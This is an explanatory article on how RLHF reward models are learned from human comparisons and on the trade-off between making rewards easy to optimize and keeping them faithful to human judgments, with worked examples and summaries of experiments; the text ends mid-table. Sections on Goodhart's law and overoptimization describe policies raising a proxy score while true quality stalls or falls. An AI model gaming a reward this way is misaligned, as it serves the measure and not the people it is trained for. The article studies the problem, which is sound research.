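# Regularizing learned reward models: ease of optimization and faithfulness to human judgments

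## How reward models are learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or a good summary. People compare responses, and a network called the reward model learns from their choices to score any response. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model stands in for human judgment during this training because the language model produces far more text than people could read.

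Developers often adjust the reward before or while training a language model on it. They may penalize extreme scores, combine several reward models, cap or rescale the output, or penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. These techniques, broadly called regularization, can make training steadier or faster. They can also change which answers score highest under the training target, and therefore how well the target matches what people chose.

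RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts it with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. RLHF is mostly used for style and for subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The three steps

Much of the recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. It first trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers, on about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 other prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters,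 a fine-tuned language model whose last layer was replaced so that it output a single number. OpenAI then adjusted the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's output as feedback.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before reinforcement learning.

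InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group whose choices weren't used in training agreed on 77.3%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences of opinion. The reward model depends on both kinds, because the usual statistical model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose the other response.

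### From choices to scores

That statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, the margin:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

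The logistic function σ converts a margin of 0 to a probability of one half and a large positive margin to a probability close to 1. Equivalently, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, and that people prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons and B to C in 60%. The score margin is log(70/30), or 0.847, between A and B, and log(60/40), or 0.405, between B and C. Setting C's score to 0 determines the other two scores. The last column below gives the reference policy, which produces C, the least popular answer, half the time.

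| Answer | Score | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.253 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.405 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

A real reward model has to find such scores for responses it meets as text. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is logistic regression on score differences. The example shows why the loss is lowest when the margin between A and B equals the log-odds, 0.847. At that margin, the loss is 0.357 each time a person chooses A and 1.204 each time a person chooses B, which averages 0.611 over a 70 to 30 split. A margin of 2 would lower the loss on the majority's choices to 0.127 but raise it on the minority's to 2.127, so the average would rise to 0.727.

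Real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), and one choice cannot reveal a 70 to 30 split. The network has to infer the split from similar pairs, so the margin for any particular pair is partly a guess. If all the labels for some kind of pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so nothing limits how large the margin can get.

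### What the comparisons fix and what they leave free

Adding 10 to all three scores gives A 11.253, B 10.405 and C 10, but changes none of the margins or predicted preferences. Comparisons therefore leave one constant undetermined for each prompt, and its value after training is accidental. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the standard training objective. The constant is therefore harmless for a single reward model in that setting. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

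The constant matters when comparing scores across prompts, since a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which response is better. It also matters when developers combine reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different constant.

Even the margins between scores can't be determined without enough comparisons. If nobody had compared C with A or B, its score could be anything relative to theirs. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. The condition is somewhat looser for reward models because they generalize from features of the text, but the margin between two kinds of response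 is an extrapolation if no similar comparison links them.

Comparisons can determine the margins between answers well only because people's choices are noisy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise carry more information than unlimited comparisons without noise. If everyone always picked the better answer, the data would show that A beats B and B beats C, but not by how much. The result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people's choices are unlikely to fit that form perfectly.

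Under this assumption, if A beats B by 0.847 and B beats C by 0.405, A must beat C by 1.253, so people should prefer A to C about 78 to 22, but their actual preferences may differ. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If people in fact prefer A to C only 65 to 35, no three scores can match all three splits. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the closest fit, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted preferences are about 65 to 35 for A over B, 55 to 45 for B over C, and 70 to 30 for A over C, each about five points off. If the dataset contained many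 more comparisons of A with C, the model would fit that pair better and the others worse, so the choice of what to compare also affects the scores.

Data that pass the cycle test can still mislead. A general liking for familiar formats or short answers fits a Bradley-Terry score, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* observes, but people might not have that preference if they read with full attention. The margin between two scores is evidence of how reliably people choose one response over the other, but inferring how much they care about the choice requires a further assumption. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* compares a case where the rejected response has an obvious spelling error with one where it contains dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone makes the same choice in each case, so the choice frequencies are the same and so are the Bradley-Terry margins.

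### Training a policy against the score

The simplest goal for the policy would be the highest possible expected score. Developers usually add a charge for distance from the reference policy, and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the new policy puts a lot of probability on responses that were rare before. The coefficient β sets the price. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026.

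In the example, the reference policy has an expected score of 0.372 and pays no penalty. A policy that always answers A has an expected score of 1.253, and its KL divergence is log(1/0.2), or 1.609. At β = 1 the objective gives it −0.357, which is worse than no training at all. At β = 0.1 it gets 1.092, far better than the reference policy. The same human preferences can thus recommend quite different behaviour depending on one number that no labeler chose. (The policy with the highest value for a given β has a simple closed form, and usually keeps some probability on all three answers.)

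Best-of-n sampling avoids reinforcement learning. The unchanged reference policy produces n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the probability of A in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.59, and that of C falls from 0.5 to 0.06. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every margin would not change these probabilities, although it would change the balance between reward and penalty in the objective above.

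Both methods optimize the learned score rather than human judgment itself. The learned score is called the proxy reward, and the standard it stands in for is called the gold reward. To study the gap between them without paying for large numbers of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which were used to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The design makes large experiments affordable, but Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels lacked the noise that reveals how strongly one response is preferred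 over another. They had to rescale the proxy scores afterwards, using labels that included the gold model's degree of confidence.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selecting for a high proxy score selects both good responses and responses that the proxy overrates. Suppose a proxy wrongly scores B at 1.9 but scores A and C correctly. Best-of-4 then returns B 76% of the time and A 18%. The average gold score is 0.53, above the reference policy's 0.372 but well below the 0.88 that correct scores would have produced. Stronger optimization can even make responses worse while the proxy score keeps rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization.

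### Faithfulness and optimizability

A reward used for training therefore has to be both faithful and optimizable. Faithfulness is how closely the reward the policy receives agrees with people's judgments, in both order and strength. If people prefer A to B by 70 to 30, a faithful reward scores A above B by about the margin that split implies. The definition specifies the reward the policy receives because a reward model may fit the comparisons well and then have its output capped, averaged or rescaled. Optimizability is how quickly and stably a policy can raise its expected score under a given reward.

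Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when reward variance is low, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is the spread of scores over responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model can therefore be more faithful to human judgments without making training faster.

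The example shows how independent the two quantities are. The faithful scores have a variance of 0.225 under the reference policy. Swapping the scores of A and C, so that C gets 1.253 and A gets 0, leaves the overall scale unchanged but ranks every pair wrongly. The variance still rises to 0.274, because the reference policy produces C so often. The reversed reward therefore looks slightly better on variance, the measure that governs the early speed of training.

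A reward model that faithfully reflects the strength of human preferences can be harder to optimize. When people split 52 to 48, the faithful margin is only 0.08, which gives a policy almost no signal. A developer who wants faster progress has reason to stretch that margin, but the stretched reward then treats a near tie as a clear preference. A few pairs with very large margins can also dominate training, and a developer who compresses them for stability discards information about where people were nearly unanimous.

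## What makes a reward easy to optimize

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by sampling responses and shifting probability toward those that score above its average. If all the sampled responses score about the same, training gives it little signal, even when all are poor and a much better response exists. The speed of training therefore depends on how much the reward varies across the responses the policy already produces.

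### Why the gradient vanishes

Algorithms such as PPO estimate the gradient of the expected score, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the score fastest. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by making each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If V is the policy's expected score, the effect of response y's logit on V is

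∂V/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − V).

In the example with answers A, B and C, V is 0.372 under the reference policy, so the effect is 0.176 for A, 0.010 for B and −0.186 for C. Training starts by making A more likely and C less likely, and hardly changes the probability of B. If the three scores were within 0.01 of one another, none of these effects could exceed 0.005 in size. The formula also multiplies by the response's probability, so an excellent answer that the policy almost never gives has almost no influence on the first steps.

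Reward variance combines these two facts in one number. For a given prompt and policy, it is the average squared distance of a response's score from V:

Var = E[(r(y) − V)²].

In the example, A contributes 0.2 × 0.881² = 0.155, B contributes less than 0.001, and C contributes 0.5 × 0.372² = 0.069, which together make up the 0.225 given earlier. The same number is half the average squared margin between two responses drawn independently from the policy, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. (Reinforcement learning researchers more often use "variance" for the noise in gradient estimates, which they want to keep low. Reward variance is a different quantity.)

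Real language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and different responses share parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient still vanishes. For any prompt, its length is at most

6 · L · γ · Var^(1/3),

where L is the number of tokens in a response and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each of its iterations. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't remove the problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so prompts whose responses all score alike still contribute almost nothing.

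Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that three of the seven text-generation datasets in a benchmark had many prompts with almost no reward variance and a poor average reward. Reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding randomness didn't solve the problem, but a short round of supervised training on example answers helped. On some datasets, supervised training with examples for 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all the prompts.

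### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues ruled this out. They showed that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

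(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over the training prompts and the variance is the one under the initial policy. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds with or without a KL penalty, and it covers the gold reward as well as the proxy that the policy trains on.

The proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The constant also depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and that sensitivity could in principle grow enough during training to make up for low variance. The bound guarantees slow training when variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast training when variance is high.

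A second theorem shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with a very inaccurate one. It assumes a policy with a separate logit for every response to every prompt. The accurate reward in the proof ranks all responses correctly but gives them scores within an interval of width 1/T. Training then takes a time at least proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The inaccurate reward gives the top score to one good response and much lower scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. With N possible responses, it ranks at most a fraction 2/N of the pairs correctly. If the KL penalty is small enough, the policy still learns to produce the good response in a time that depends mainly on that response's initial probability.

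The inaccurate reward succeeds because the response it scores highest is a good one. If that response were bad and the spread of scores were the same, the reward would train the policy just as fast toward a bad response. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a policy well and others badly, and that accurate rewards usually perform better later in training. The theorem doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward always gives the best possible result.

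### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. The policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B, which they first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They then trained five reward models on 33,135 prompts, each with a pair of responses that ArmoRM had ranked. The policy had written both responses (on-policy pairs) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model. The remaining pairs came from the public dataset UltraFeedback (off-policy pairs).

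The sixth reward model was made artificially by multiplying all of ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts used for reinforcement learning. It ranked every pair correctly, but on those prompts it gave different responses nearly equal scores.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
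| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

To compare the rewards fairly, the experimenters divided each one by its standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so each figure in the table is the share of the variance that is between responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of ArmoRM's variance is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy learn which response to prefer. Some of the variation between prompts in a learned reward is accidental, because adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change how they compare.

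The policy was then trained against each reward with a policy gradient method that samples two responses per prompt. The first epoch covered half of the 8,284 prompts. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after that epoch correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.397 with accuracy (averaged over on-policy and off-policy pairs). The average of variance and accuracy was a better predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.940. The accurate model with low variance did worse than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

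The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the artificial model. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so comparing those five cannot establish which of the two made training faster. The artificial model separates them, but it gives almost no guidance on half of the prompts, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model like that.

The advantage of high variance also faded. Over six epochs, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on the proxies than for those trained directly on the gold reward, and in some cases it fell. Policies trained on more accurate rewards usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

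Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives the correlations after one epoch.

| Set-up | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy and gold gain | Both combined and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.397 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.125 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | −0.235 | 0.286 |
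| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.057 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.248 | 0.808 |

Reward variance predicts the proxy gain well in nearly every set-up, as the theory implies. Its correlation with the gold gain is much weaker with the smaller model. In the set-up with the lowest correlations, the five trained reward models had nearly the same variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, which made any relationship hard to detect. All of these correlations are uncertain because each set-up has only six reward models.

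### The best reward depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward and the policy. If a weaker policy gives A 1% of the time, B 30% and C 69%, the variance of the faithful scores in the example is 0.047 instead of 0.225, because the policy rarely produces A, the answer that stands out.

Razin and colleagues built their third theorem on this. Suppose there are two good responses and two rewards, each of which gives 1 to a different good response and −1 to everything else. A policy that already gives the first response fairly often learns quickly from the first reward, but it can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second if it almost never gives the second response. A policy that gives the second response fairly often and the first almost never learns faster from the second reward. Both policies have the same expected gold reward at the start, so the difference isn't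 due to one being more capable.

To test this, they trained several policies with four public reward models. The gains in gold reward after two epochs were as follows.

| Initial policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
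| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.101 |

Training with RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gains of any reward model for Llama-3.2-1B, but the smallest for the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model. The instruction-tuned version's responses also differed less in score, with a reward variance of 0.261 to 0.336, compared with 0.500 to 0.644 for the other version. It improved less under every reward model.

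RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policies' own responses. Optimizing Pythia-2.8B against it raised its score by 0.583, about twice the increase that GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's own score showed. But the gold reward rose by only 0.094, compared with 0.167 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. High variance made the reward easy to optimize, but much of that optimization didn't improve the gold reward.

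The evidence that the ranking of reward models changes between policies is weaker. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four gold gains ranged from 0.091 to 0.099, a spread within run-to-run variation. The advantage of RM-Tulu-V2-8B for Llama-3.2-1B also disappeared with a different training algorithm.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, provides independent evidence that how easy a reward is to optimize depends on the policy. Reward models built on a different language model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged in PPO. This fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't show that reward variance is the cause.

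### Raising the variance deliberately

If low variance slows training, multiplying all scores by a number c may not help, even though it multiplies the variance by c². Razin and colleagues warn that this also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change their results in preliminary experiments.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more elaborate method. For each group of responses to a prompt, it chooses new scores that maximize variance under three conditions: the scores stay within fixed limits, their average under the initial policy stays the same, and no response overtakes another. These scores take at most three distinct values: the upper limit, the lower limit and one value in between. Each group in the experiments had eight responses, so many of them ended up tied.

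In the A, B, C example, with limits of −1 and 2, the method changes the scores from 1.253, 0.405 and 0 to 2, 1.574 and −1. This raises the variance from 0.225 to 1.905 and preserves the order, but the margin between A and B falls from 0.847 to 0.426, while the margin between B and C rises from 0.405 to 2.574. People preferred A to B by 70 to 30 and B to C by 60 to 40. The new scores correspond to about 60 to 40 and 93 to 7, which makes the originally weaker preference for B over C by far the stronger of the two.

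Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with two public reward models, averaging four runs for each method. The gold reward, again ArmoRM, rose faster with the adjusted scores than with the original ones. This supports spreading scores out in practice, but it tests the theory only weakly, because their training algorithm divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. That step cancels any change in overall scale, so the improvement must come from changes in the relative spacing of the scores.

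### When mediocre responses get in the way

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, examines how a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses even when the reward is correct. This happens because the gradient formula above multiplies a response's advantage over the average by its probability. For the weaker policy that gives A only 1% of the time, the gradient of the expected score is 0.011 with respect to A's logit and 0.081 with respect to B's. Training therefore raises B's logit about seven times as fast, although A is the better answer.

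Shang and colleagues proved that this detour can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response, and the gradient then vanishes because nearly all of the policy's responses are the same. In their simulations, the best response scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When they lowered the mediocre response's score to −1, the policy learned the best one without the detour. The proof assumes that responses share no features. If the mediocre and best responses do share features, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

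An incorrect reward can therefore train a policy faster than the correct one. In the example, scoring B the same as C would remove the detour through B, but it would also erase people's 60 to 40 preference between the two.

The same study gives a case where the reward with higher variance can be harder to optimize. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response met both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. Suppose a model meets the easy constraint half the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. Partial credit then has a variance of 0.067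 and the all-or-nothing reward only 0.010, yet partial credit is more likely to leave the hard constraint unlearned. For some other pairs of constraints, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

These mechanisms help explain why accuracy predicts the results of training poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gold gains with several versions of accuracy. One version did not count a wrong ranking if the rejected responses all scored below the policy's average, since training rarely makes such responses more likely. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but no version's correlation with the gains reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

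*R-Align* (2026) found similarly weak correlations, between 0.220 and 0.382, for generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. A measure that also accounted for the quality of the reasoning had correlations above 0.92. Accuracy therefore misses flawed reasoning as well as variance, since a reward model can reach the right verdict for reasons that fail on new responses.

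### Smoothness and feedback for parts of a response

The bounds so far limit how fast training can be when reward variance is low. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a bound in the other direction in *MMR1*, showing that the expected gain from one training step is at least proportional to the reward variance. They assume that the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant c times the variance. For a policy with one logit per response, c can be almost as small as the probability of the rarest response, so the guarantee is weak when most of the variance comes from a response that the policy rarely gives.

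The theorem also limits the step size, and the limit shrinks as the objective becomes more curved. On a strongly curved objective, the gradient changes quickly as the parameters move, so a large step in its initial direction can lower the score. A smoother objective allows larger steps at the same reward variance. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, aiming for similar stability.

Leng and colleagues used their result to choose training prompts. For tasks with right and wrong answers, a prompt that the policy solves with probability p has reward variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Their method favours prompts with p near one half, along with prompts that produce varied lines of reasoning. This shifts the training objective toward prompts where the policy's results are mixed, but the reward of each response stays the same.

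More detailed feedback can also make a reward easier to optimize. A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response, which doesn't show how much each sentence contributed. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the score among the sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. It estimates how much a sentence matters by replacing it with alternatives and measuring how the reward model's score changes. The sentence scores always add up to the original score.

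Finer feedback isn't always better. Chen and colleagues argue that splitting a response's reward directly among its tokens amplifies errors in the reward model, because people judged whole responses and a single token often means little by itself. In their experiments, splitting the reward among sentences first made training more stable. The split still depends on how the reward model's score changes when the text is altered, since no person said which sentence made a response better.

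## Measuring how far a reward departs from human judgments

Making a reward easier to optimize helps only if the reward still matches human judgments. Researchers check this by counting correctly ranked pairs, by comparing reward margins with how often people agree, or by computing a distance between two whole reward functions. The same reward can do well on one measure and poorly on another, because each measure leaves out something that another includes.

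### Ranking accuracy

When people disagree, even a perfectly faithful reward won't reach 100% accuracy against their individual choices. In the example with answers A, B and C, the faithful scores match 70% of people's choices between A and B, 60% between B and C, and 78% between A and C, or 69% on average. An accuracy of 69% is therefore the best possible on these pairs, though it would be poor on pairs where everyone agrees.

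Benchmarks can avoid this ceiling by using questions with a defensible right answer. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Checking programs, majority votes, language model judges or manual review determined which response was correct, depending on the domain. The score measures agreement with a standard of correctness, which may differ from people's preferences. *R-Align* reports that Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in 92.0% of pairs drawn from RewardBench 2, but in only 62.7% of pairs from PPE-Preference, a dataset of human choices. Some of that gap must come from disagreement among the people.

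Scores in the sixth domain, Ties, also depend on margins. Its questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses, while benchmarks mostly contain text from other models. In Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the reward model trained without any of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five trained models on public pairs and the least accurate on the policy's own. Policies trained with reward models that had this accuracy pattern learned poorly, and their gold reward tended to fall later in training. Measuring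 accuracy on the policy's own responses is therefore more informative, but a measurement made at the start becomes outdated as the policy changes.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs whose margin implies a 70% preference for the first response, people prefer it 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) defines as the average gap between the predicted and true probabilities. To estimate it, evaluators sort pairs into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often people chose the first response. Because each bin pools many pairs, this works even with a single human choice per pair.

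Datasets store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that this calculation goes wrong if it always uses the probability that the model gave to the chosen one. The outcome is then always a win, so only a model that gives every chosen response 100% can have zero error. The faithful scores for A and B would get an error of 0.42, even though they match the 70 to 30 split exactly. Listing the two responses in random order fixes this. The same study found that adding noise to the training labels reduced calibration error, probably because some disagreement keeps the margins from growing without limit.

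A reward model can be calibrated and still be useless. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, which is calibrated when the order within each pair is random. A calibrated model can also make errors that cancel out. If it predicts 60% for two equally common kinds of pairs, it is calibrated overall even when people split 50 to 50 on one kind and 70 to 30 on the other.

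*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. It used the softmax function to convert each model's scores for the four responses to a prompt into the probability that each response is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where one slip can make a response wrong. Since only one response per prompt is correct, the experiment tests whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being right, not whether its margins reflect how divided people are.

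The evidence on that question is less favourable. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs on which annotators disagreed, and traced most of the disagreement to underspecified tasks and differences in response style. Standard Bradley-Terry reward models failed to account for this disagreement. Such a failure might hardly change the calibration error averaged over a dataset in which most pairs are easy.

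### Distances between reward functions

Accuracy and calibration are measured on a set of test pairs, while a reward distance compares two reward functions over everything a policy could do. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because doubling every score makes the difference large without changing which policy is better. Two rewards with very small scores can also be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

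Researchers developed these distances for tasks with many steps, where R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Potential shaping is one way to change a reward without affecting which policies are better. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. If a prompt is the starting state and a complete response is the only action, this term is the constant per prompt that comparisons leave undetermined.

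Gleave and colleagues proposed the first of these distances, EPIC, in 2020. It removes potential shaping by replacing the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the expectation draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from fixed distributions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over random steps, which also removes any difference in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

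EPIC's random draws include steps that can't happen in the task. DARD (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the next states from the task's real dynamics, but impossible steps can still affect the result. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three states that always follow one another in a cycle. In it, two rewards are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

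STARC is a family of distances designed to avoid these problems. It first removes potential shaping and also any difference in how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, since only the average affects a policy's expected reward. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, let V(s) be its expected future reward from state s, and replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

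over the states S′ that can follow. The second step divides the result by its length, so that scale doesn't matter. The third step measures the distance between the two standardized rewards.

For a single prompt, the first step subtracts the average score. With equal weight on each answer, the faithful scores become 0.700, −0.147 and −0.553. Dividing these scores by their Euclidean length, 0.904, gives 0.774, −0.163 and −0.611. If a proxy scores C at 1.5 instead of 0, its standardized scores are 0.246, −0.797 and 0.551. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of standardized scores is 1.426, out of a maximum of 2.

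What makes STARC useful is its connection to regret, the gold reward lost by following the proxy's preference between two policies. Write J₁(π) for a policy's expected gold reward and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

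where d is the STARC distance. They also proved a matching lower bound. For some smaller constant L, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors. EPIC has neither property when regret is measured against the range of gold reward that policies can achieve.

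The next table applies these measures to four rewards for A, B and C. The third row uses the scores from Yang and colleagues' method for increasing reward variance. The calibration gap is the average over the three pairs, and the last column gives the worst-case regret as a share of the gold reward's range.

| Reward | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Calibration gap | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
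|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.253, 0.405, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All scores doubled | 2.506, 0.811, 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.128 | 0 | 0% |
| Variance increased | 2, 1.574, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.200 | 0.584 | 53% |
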